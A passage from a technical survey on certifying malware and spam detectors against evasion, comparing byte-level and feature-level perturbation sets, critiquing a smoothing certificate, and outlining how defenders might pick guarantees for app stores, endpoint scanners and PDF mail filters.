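| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest on selected features | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest with adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |

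The linear layer clearly matters, because monotonicity alone made the network worse on both measures, and adding the layer made it better than the ordinary network on both. But 8 of the 200 files (4%) still evaded ERDALT, and none would have under the conditions of Proposition 3. Either the attacks produced vectors that weren't in the training examples, or the trained layer violated its constraint on some that were. The attacks came from the same toolkit as the training examples, so attacks from a new toolkit would probably succeed more often.

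The random forest on selected features beat ERDALT on both measures, but it isn't monotone and so has no certificate. ERDALT may have the advantage of keeping more of the data. In one category of EMBER features, selection kept nothing and ERDALT kept 84.9%. Gimenez and colleagues suggest that for byte and string features, the layer turns fragile features into robust combinations. Where those features are proportions, some of the combinations are probably robust only against the attacks in the sample, because no combination of proportions alone resists every possible addition.

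### A small ball around an EMBER vector

Giri and colleagues claim a certificate against metamorphic engines, which rewrite a program's machine code without changing what it does. Their certified set is a Euclidean ball around the program's EMBER features, with a radius of about 0.3 when all 50 votes agree. The proof behind that radius doesn't apply, because most features get no noise. Even if the ball were valid, the certificate would cover a rewritten program only if its features fell inside the ball.

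The answer depends on the units of the features. Giri and colleagues describe extracting, storing and grouping the features and then adding noise, but they mention no rescaling step. Many EMBER features, such as counts and sizes, are whole numbers in their natural units, so any change to one is at least 1, which is more than three times the radius. If the features are not rescaled, the ball contains no program in which even one count or size has changed.

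Features measured on a small scale can change without leaving the certified set. If an engine rewrites 1,000 bytes of a 250,000-byte file without changing its length, the shares of the 256 byte values move by a Euclidean distance of at most about 0.006. A rewrite that only swapped instructions of equal length and left every count unchanged could therefore lie well within the certified set, but one that lengthened a section by a single byte would fall outside it.

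Rescaling the features would make the ball less arbitrary, but it wouldn't prove that the ball contains every edit an attacker could make. If the designer divides each feature by its standard deviation, and the number of imports has a standard deviation of 100, one more import moves that feature by only 0.01. A radius of 0.3 would then allow 30 extra imports if nothing else changed. But edits rarely change only one feature. An edit that moves nine features by 0.1 standard deviations each covers a total distance of 0.1 · √9, or 0.3, which uses the whole radius. Size features would remain a problem because an attacker can append as much data as they like.

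Giri and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that rewritten programs stay close to the originals. The first is their report that the cosine similarity between the two feature vectors is above 99% for most files. Cosine similarity measures the angle between vectors, so vectors with very large entries can be far apart even when that angle is small. For two vectors of Euclidean length 250,000, which a single size feature could produce, a similarity of 99% corresponds to a distance of about 35,000, and 99.9999% to about 350.

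Their other evidence is a t-SNE plot of 15 pairs of original and rewritten files. They say the plot shows the exact distance the engine creates, but t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane, tries to keep neighbours together and doesn't preserve distances. They had the feature vectors of both versions of each file, so they could have tested containment directly by reporting how many pairs lie within the certified radius.

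They also search for the largest noise level σ that keeps the lower bound on the vote share above one half, and describe the result as the maximum certified radius. Their formula for the radius multiplies σ by Φ⁻¹ of the vote share, which is close to zero when the share is barely above one half. The largest σ that passes their test would therefore give a radius close to zero.

### A rewriting test that the undefended model passes

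To test the defence, Giri and colleagues ran a metamorphic engine on the malicious test files and extracted feature vectors from the output. They then set some feature groups in these vectors to zero and added Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of malware each detector still caught.

| Change to the malicious files | Undefended detector | Smoothed detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting alone | 99.80% | 99.86% |
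| Rewriting, and noise on 10% of feature groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewriting, and noise on 20% | 91.92% | 99.78% |
| Rewriting, and noise on 40% | 84.14% | 99.60% |

Rewriting alone did not help malware evade the undefended detector, which caught 99.77% of the malware in the ordinary test set and 99.80% of the rewritten files. Giri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that metamorphic transformations significantly degrade standard detectors. Their explanation of these detection rates, that rewriting hardly affects high-level structural features, fits the data much better.

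The experiment therefore can't show that smoothing helps against rewriting, because there was nothing to defend against. It also provides little evidence about attackers who try to evade detection. As described, the engine altered each file without using the detector, whereas an evasion attack uses the detector's scores or internals to choose among many possible edits.

The other rows test the smoothed detector on the same kind of noise it was trained on, malware vectors with missing groups and Gaussian noise. Many of these vectors probably don't correspond to any program. For example, if a zeroed group contained the shares of 50 byte values, the remaining shares would no longer add up to 100%. So the noise test includes large changes that attackers can't make, and the certified ball may still leave out small edits available to them.

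### Training on vectors, attacking with programs

Even without a valid certificate, training a detector on altered feature vectors might make real program edits less effective at evading it. This would be convenient because altered vectors are much faster to generate than altered programs. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), a standard gradient attack on the feature vector took 0.002 seconds per example for a Windows malware detector, while AIMED, an attack that modifies actual Windows files, took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, 10,000 altered vectors take 20 seconds to generate and 10,000 altered programs take more than five days.

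One study compared three tasks: classifying text, detecting botnet traffic and detecting malware. For each, it trained some models on unrealistic examples and others on the same number of realistic ones, then tested them all against a realistic attack. A realistic example had to correspond to something an attacker could produce, such as a working program or a consistent record of network traffic. Training on unrealistic examples protected the model well in the botnet task and helped a little in the text task. In the malware task it gave no useful protection, even when the study generated more unrealistic examples.

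Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how the two kinds of attack move an input. They measure the direction of the movement and its relative size, which they call aggressiveness:

D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ).

An attack's aggressiveness is the distance it moves the input, divided by the distance from the original input to the nearest example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. If the nearest correctly classified harmless file is at distance 10 and the attack moves the malware by 2, the aggressiveness is 0.2. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic examples moved in the same directions as the realistic ones and about as far. For malware, they moved in different directions and much less far.

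This evidence is about training, and a certificate could in principle cover directions that training examples miss. But a certified ball around a feature vector has a similar weakness. It treats all directions alike, so most of its volume may correspond to changes that no program edit produces. It may also be too small to reach the vectors that real edits do produce. The botnet result suggests that feature-space methods can work when they model the attacker accurately, so the malware result shouldn't count against all of them.

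Later results by Gimenez and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained on programs that published attacks had altered. For a random forest, the share of files that resisted evasion rose from 81% to about 95%, with no loss of AUC. However, the test attacks again came from the toolkit that had produced the training examples.

In an intermediate case, Tong and colleagues trained PDF malware detectors on simulated changes to feature vectors and tested them on altered files. This training protected the detectors SL2013 and Hidost better when the simulated changes left alone the features the malware needed to work.

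## Matching the perturbation set to the attacker

An edit that takes a program outside one perturbation set may leave it inside another, so a defender needs to know how the four sets relate and which of the attacker's changes each one covers.

### Which sets contain which

The byte-level sets are nested. The Hamming ball of radius r around a file contains every file of the same length that differs from it in at most r bytes. An attacker who overwrites a block of p bytes changes at most p of them, so the modified file lies in the Hamming ball of radius p. Each changed byte counts as one substitution, so the Hamming ball lies in the Levenshtein ball of the same radius. A certificate for 134 byte edits therefore also covers overwriting any block of 134 bytes.

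The reverse inclusions don't hold. Changing the first and last bytes of the example file gives a Hamming distance of 2, but no block shorter than the file contains both bytes. Deleting the first byte and appending another at the end takes two edits, but can give a Hamming distance close to 250,000.

The four edits to the example app showed that neither feature-level set contains the other. The app has 60 of the 10,000 strings, so a ball would need a budget of 9,940 additions to contain its addition-only set. A detector with both certificates is not provably safe from an attacker who adds 50 features and removes one, because the resulting vector lies in neither set.

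Byte sets contain files and feature sets contain feature vectors, so comparing them requires an extractor. If an attacker appends two million zero bytes to a Windows program, its list of imports stays the same, but the file is two million edits away from the original. If the attacker instead changes one byte in the name of an imported library, the file is only one edit away, but one import feature disappears and another appears, so the new vector is outside the addition-only set.

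### Why a larger radius can protect less

For the example file, chunk voting with 20 windows and a 16 to 4 vote certifies a block of 50,001 bytes. Smoothing by random deletion, with 99% of the votes malicious, certifies 134 edits anywhere in the file. Neither detector is more robust in general, although the first radius is more than 370 times the second. The block set excludes a one-byte insertion in the middle of a section, and the Levenshtein ball can exclude an overwritten block of 135 bytes.

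Counting the files in each set is also a poor way to compare them. Huang and colleagues calculate that a 128-byte certificate covers more than 10^606 files around a 10 KB input. A block of 50,001 bytes in one fixed position has about 10^120,000 possible contents, but none of the resulting files is the original file with one byte inserted.

The two certificates can be compared fairly on a single kind of change, such as scattered substitutions. The 20-window certificate covers only five of these, while smoothing by deletion covers 134. But with 512-byte chunks and a vote of 391 to 98, chunk voting covers 146, more than smoothing can certify with a simple majority at a deletion rate of 99.5%. Such a vote is not unusual, because Gibert and colleagues certified 80.5% of their test files against a block covering 30% of the file, which requires about the same margin.

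So for a file of this size, the main advantage of smoothing by deletion is that it covers insertions and deletions inside a section. Its advantage is greater for shorter files. A 50,000-byte file has only 98 chunks, so the same share of malicious votes would cover fewer than 30 substitutions.

### Six changes against four sets

The table compares the sets on six changes an attacker might make. The feature columns assume a detector that records only which imports, permissions or other strings a program contains. The block column assumes chunk voting with aligned sections.

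| Attacker's change | Features added without limit | Limited features added or removed | One block of bytes | Limited byte edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Header edits | Covered if no feature records the edited fields | Covered up to a size: each recorded field uses up one or two changes | Covered up to a size if the edits lie close together | Covered up to a size: the median attacks changed 17 and 58 bytes |
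| Unlimited appended content | Covered: strings can only appear | Not covered: new strings can exceed any budget | Covered up to a size: the payload must be smaller than the file | Covered up to a size: about 136 bytes |
| Displaced code | Covered if the extractor still finds every string | Covered up to a size: few strings may change | Not covered in most cases: the moved pieces touch many chunks | Not covered: the median attack took 17.2 KB of edits |
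| Removed imports | Not covered: a feature disappears | Covered up to a size: 17 removals for the example app | Covered up to a size if the attacker overwrites bytes in place | Covered up to a size, but rarely after recompiling |
| System function replaced by an equivalent | Not covered unless one feature records both functions | Covered up to a size: one addition and one removal per function | Covered up to a size if few chunks change | Covered up to a size: each call takes a few bytes |
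| Whole-file packing | Not covered: most original strings disappear | Not covered: hundreds of features can change | Not covered: nearly every chunk changes | Not covered: nearly every byte changes |

The detectors in the feature columns do well on displaced code because they ignore where code sits in the file. For the same reason, they can't use its position as evidence that a file is malicious.

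Packing falls outside all four sets. If a packer encrypts the whole example file without changing its length, the encrypted bytes look random. By a counting argument, they are very unlikely to share a subsequence with the original longer than about a sixth of the file. The two files are therefore very likely at least 200,000 edits apart, about 1,500 times the certified radius. If the packer instead compresses the file to 100,000 bytes, the distance is at least 150,000, because the file is that many bytes shorter.

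A monotone detector can still flag a packed program by the traces the packer leaves. The certificate for the packed file then holds no matter what the attacker adds to it. But the detector must also flag every harmless program with the same traces. A defender could instead unpack files before extracting features, but the guarantee then depends on the unpacker working on every file.

### Allowing removals and unlimited additions together

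A combined set covers unlimited appended content, removed imports and replaced functions, which no single column of the table does, if it contains every vector that keeps all but at most k of the original features and adds any others. Replacing one function then counts as one removal, and the new function does not count toward k.

This set is easy to check for a monotone detector. Let x⁻ be the original vector x without the removed features. The altered vector x′ has everything in x⁻ and possibly more, so f(x′) ≥ f(x⁻) and the defender only needs to check the removals. For the app with 60 strings, that takes 60 checks for one removal, 1,770 for two and 34,220 for three.

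Certifying a linear detector against one hidden import takes one subtraction. In the import example, malware that imports ws2_32.dll (weight 2), advapi32.dll (1.5) and a third library of weight 1 scores 4.5. Hiding ws2_32.dll, the import with the largest weight, leaves 2.5, which is still above the threshold of 2. The certificate therefore covers hiding or replacing any one import, together with any number of additions. It doesn't cover two removals, which can lower the score to 1, below the threshold.

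Recent methods, such as MalSets and AdaptDel, mostly cover only one perturbation set. ERDALT, from 2025, can cover additions and replacements together, but only if the designer knows every change the attacker can cause in the features. The check above doesn't need that knowledge, although it may certify only a small number of removals.

### Certifying several properties at once

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao et al., 2021) trains classifiers to satisfy several global guarantees together. Each guarantee holds for every possible input, whereas most certificates hold for one file at a time. Certified accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle malware that looks different next year, but a global property still holds for that malware.

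Chen and colleagues distinguish low-cost features, which an attacker can change with trivial effort, from the rest. A Twitter spammer can easily post fewer links but must pay for followers. The table gives their five properties as specified for spam account detection, with the share of spam accounts caught and the share of legitimate accounts flagged. The dataset has 40,000 accounts and 15 features.

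| Property | What it guarantees | Spam caught | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary boosted trees) | Nothing | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonicity | The score never moves in the wrong direction when a chosen feature rises | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | Changing one low-cost feature to any value moves the score by at most 8 | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | If the model is at least 98% confident that an account is spam, changing one low-cost feature can't reverse the verdict | 86.1% | 2.6% |
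| Redundancy | Reversing such a verdict takes changes in at least two groups of low-cost features | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | Moving every feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations moves the score by at most 5 | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five | All of the above | 81.6% | 2.4% |

The classifier adds up scores from logic rules. In an example that detects web pages secretly mining cryptocurrency, one rule subtracts 1.99 from the score if the page doesn't use WebAssembly, a fast format for browser code, and runs at most one background thread. A page is classified as malicious if its total score is 0 or more.

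Training alternates between a "booster", which adds a decision tree to improve accuracy, and a "fixer", which repairs any broken properties. The fixer translates the whole classifier into an integer program, a system of linear constraints on yes-or-no variables, and uses a solver to search for two inputs that violate a property. In the mining example, the solver finds that a page with one thread scores higher than the same page with three. The fixer adds a constraint that forbids this ordering, retrains for one pass through the data, and runs the solver again. When the solver proves that no violation exists, the property holds for all inputs. The procedure always ends, but it may not find a classifier.

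Enforcing all five properties lowered the share of spam caught by 5.4 percentage points at almost the same false positive rate. This is less than the sum of the losses from enforcing each property separately, partly because the properties overlap. For example, the model trained for redundancy also satisfied stability and high confidence. False positives rose more for mining pages, where the classifier with four properties still caught every malicious page but flagged 3.2% of harmless ones, up from 0.3%. Each property alone had left that rate at 0.3%.

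Training is also slow. The median training time was 25 minutes for the mining data and 29 hours for the spam accounts, compared with about a minute for ordinary boosted trees. It was three days for the largest dataset, which has 422,672 spam and ordinary links with 25 features. Chen and colleagues report no model with all the properties for that dataset. They didn't test malware files, whose detectors often use thousands of features.

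The high-confidence property lets a designer keep features that attackers can easily change. Trees trained without the four easily changed features caught 79.9% of the spam links. The high-confidence model used them and caught 97.6%, but it also flagged 5.4% of harmless links. Gimenez and colleagues' approach would have dropped these features.

These guarantees depend heavily on their constants. If the usual sigmoid function converts the score to a probability, 98% confidence corresponds to a score of 3.9. With a stability constant of 8, the guarantee covers only verdicts with a score of at least 8, or about 99.97% confidence.

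Global properties can be chained, unlike most certificates for single files. Suppose the model is at least 98% confident, and a spammer raises some monotone features and changes one low-cost feature. The first change can't lower the score, so the model stays at least 98% confident and the high-confidence property covers the second change. Chaining fails if the first change lowers the score too far. For example, a small change to every feature can lower the score by 5, after which the high-confidence property may no longer apply.

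### A procedure for choosing

A defender can choose a set in five steps:

1. List the changes that the attacker can make to a program, and what each one costs.
2. Test containment by making those changes to sample programs and checking whether the results stay in the candidate set. A sample can rule a set out but can't prove containment.
3. Pick the smallest set that holds the changes, combining sets if necessary.
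4. Measure how much malware the detector catches, with and without the certificate, at the same false positive rate.
5. State which changes the set leaves out.

Price data can help with the first step. Chen and colleagues collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, against $298 for those advertised with longer names. The researchers therefore treated name length as a low-cost feature only for names of five or more characters. A malware defender could similarly use the prices of packers or stolen signing keys to judge which changes are low-cost for an attacker.

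The fourth step matters because enforcing robustness can worsen either error rate. The mining classifier's four properties did not lower its detection rate, but they led to more than ten times as many false alarms. If the error rates rise too much, the defender can use better features or remove from the list a change that few attackers would make.

### An Android app store

An app store's attackers can transplant harmless code into their apps, replace system functions, and rename or encrypt strings. Transplants can add too many features for a small limit on additions to cover, so the store needs the addition-only set. Allowing a few removals as well would cover replaced functions.

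Renaming is harder to cover. The store could ignore component names and web addresses, but then the detector would lose useful evidence. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year. Even in the training year, a vocabulary of 10,000 strings included a median of only 28% of an app's strings. MalSets does better partly because it also uses the strings outside the vocabulary, but many of those are presumably names that an attacker can choose freely.

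Their dataset holds about 4,700 apps a month, roughly nine-tenths of them harmless. At a false positive rate of 1%, a store receiving that many apps would have about 42 false alarms a month, few enough for analysts to check. Their F1 scores don't measure how much malware each detector would catch at that rate, so the store would have to measure it. The store should probably run an ordinary detector beside the monotone one, as Incer and colleagues did for Windows programs, and state that the certificate doesn't cover renaming, encryption or hidden calls.

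### A Windows endpoint scanner

A scanner on a user's computer has to be fast, which favours chunk voting over smoothing by deletion. Attackers can edit headers, insert content between sections, append data, move code and pack the whole file. Chunk voting can cover the first three together by adding up the chunks that each change can affect, as Gibert and colleagues do.

Suppose the example file has 489 chunks of 512 bytes, of which 391 vote malicious, giving a margin of 293. Rewriting a header that fills two chunks reduces the margin by at most 4. With the corrected count, inserting 4,096 bytes after the headers reduces it by at most 10, and appending 10,000 bytes reduces it by at most 22. The remaining margin of 257 is enough to cover a new section of about 130,000 bytes and its header entry. An attacker could make all four changes at once and the verdict would still be malicious.

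Gibert and colleagues tested a similar combination, which also extended the gaps between sections. They certified 81.6% of the malicious test files with MalConv as the base network, 73.0% with AvastConv and 69.6% with MalConvGCT. Some of the difference may come from chunk size, since the other two networks used larger chunks.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At the 0.5% false alarm rate that Huang and colleagues fixed for their detectors, scanning a computer with 20,000 program files would produce 100 false alarms. A scanner needs a much lower rate, and the certified detector might then miss far more malware than the published accuracies suggest. The certificate also doesn't cover displaced code, packing, or payloads larger than the margin allows.

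### A PDF mail filter

Someone who sends malicious PDFs can add pages, delete metadata, or move a script from one trigger to another. Separate guarantees for insertion and removal don't cover a moved script, but the combined perturbation set does if it lets the attacker delete one branch and insert anything anywhere.

With a monotone detector and 42 branches, certifying a file against this set takes 42 checks, each with one branch missing. These checks are hard to pass because one of them removes the branch that triggers the script, and the detector must still flag what is left, which may be harmless. This may be why only 7.7% of the malicious test files passed the checks with the monotone trees. The designer would have to train the detector to pass the checks and accept more false alarms.

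The filter also has to decode alternative spellings of tag names. Its certificates for known malware don't cover a malicious script hidden in a harmless document. The rule that flags every PDF with JavaScript would catch many such files, but at the 4% false positive rate that Tong and colleagues measured, it would also flag 40,000 of every million harmless attachments. A mail filter can make these false alarms less disruptive by removing the script and delivering the rest of the document.
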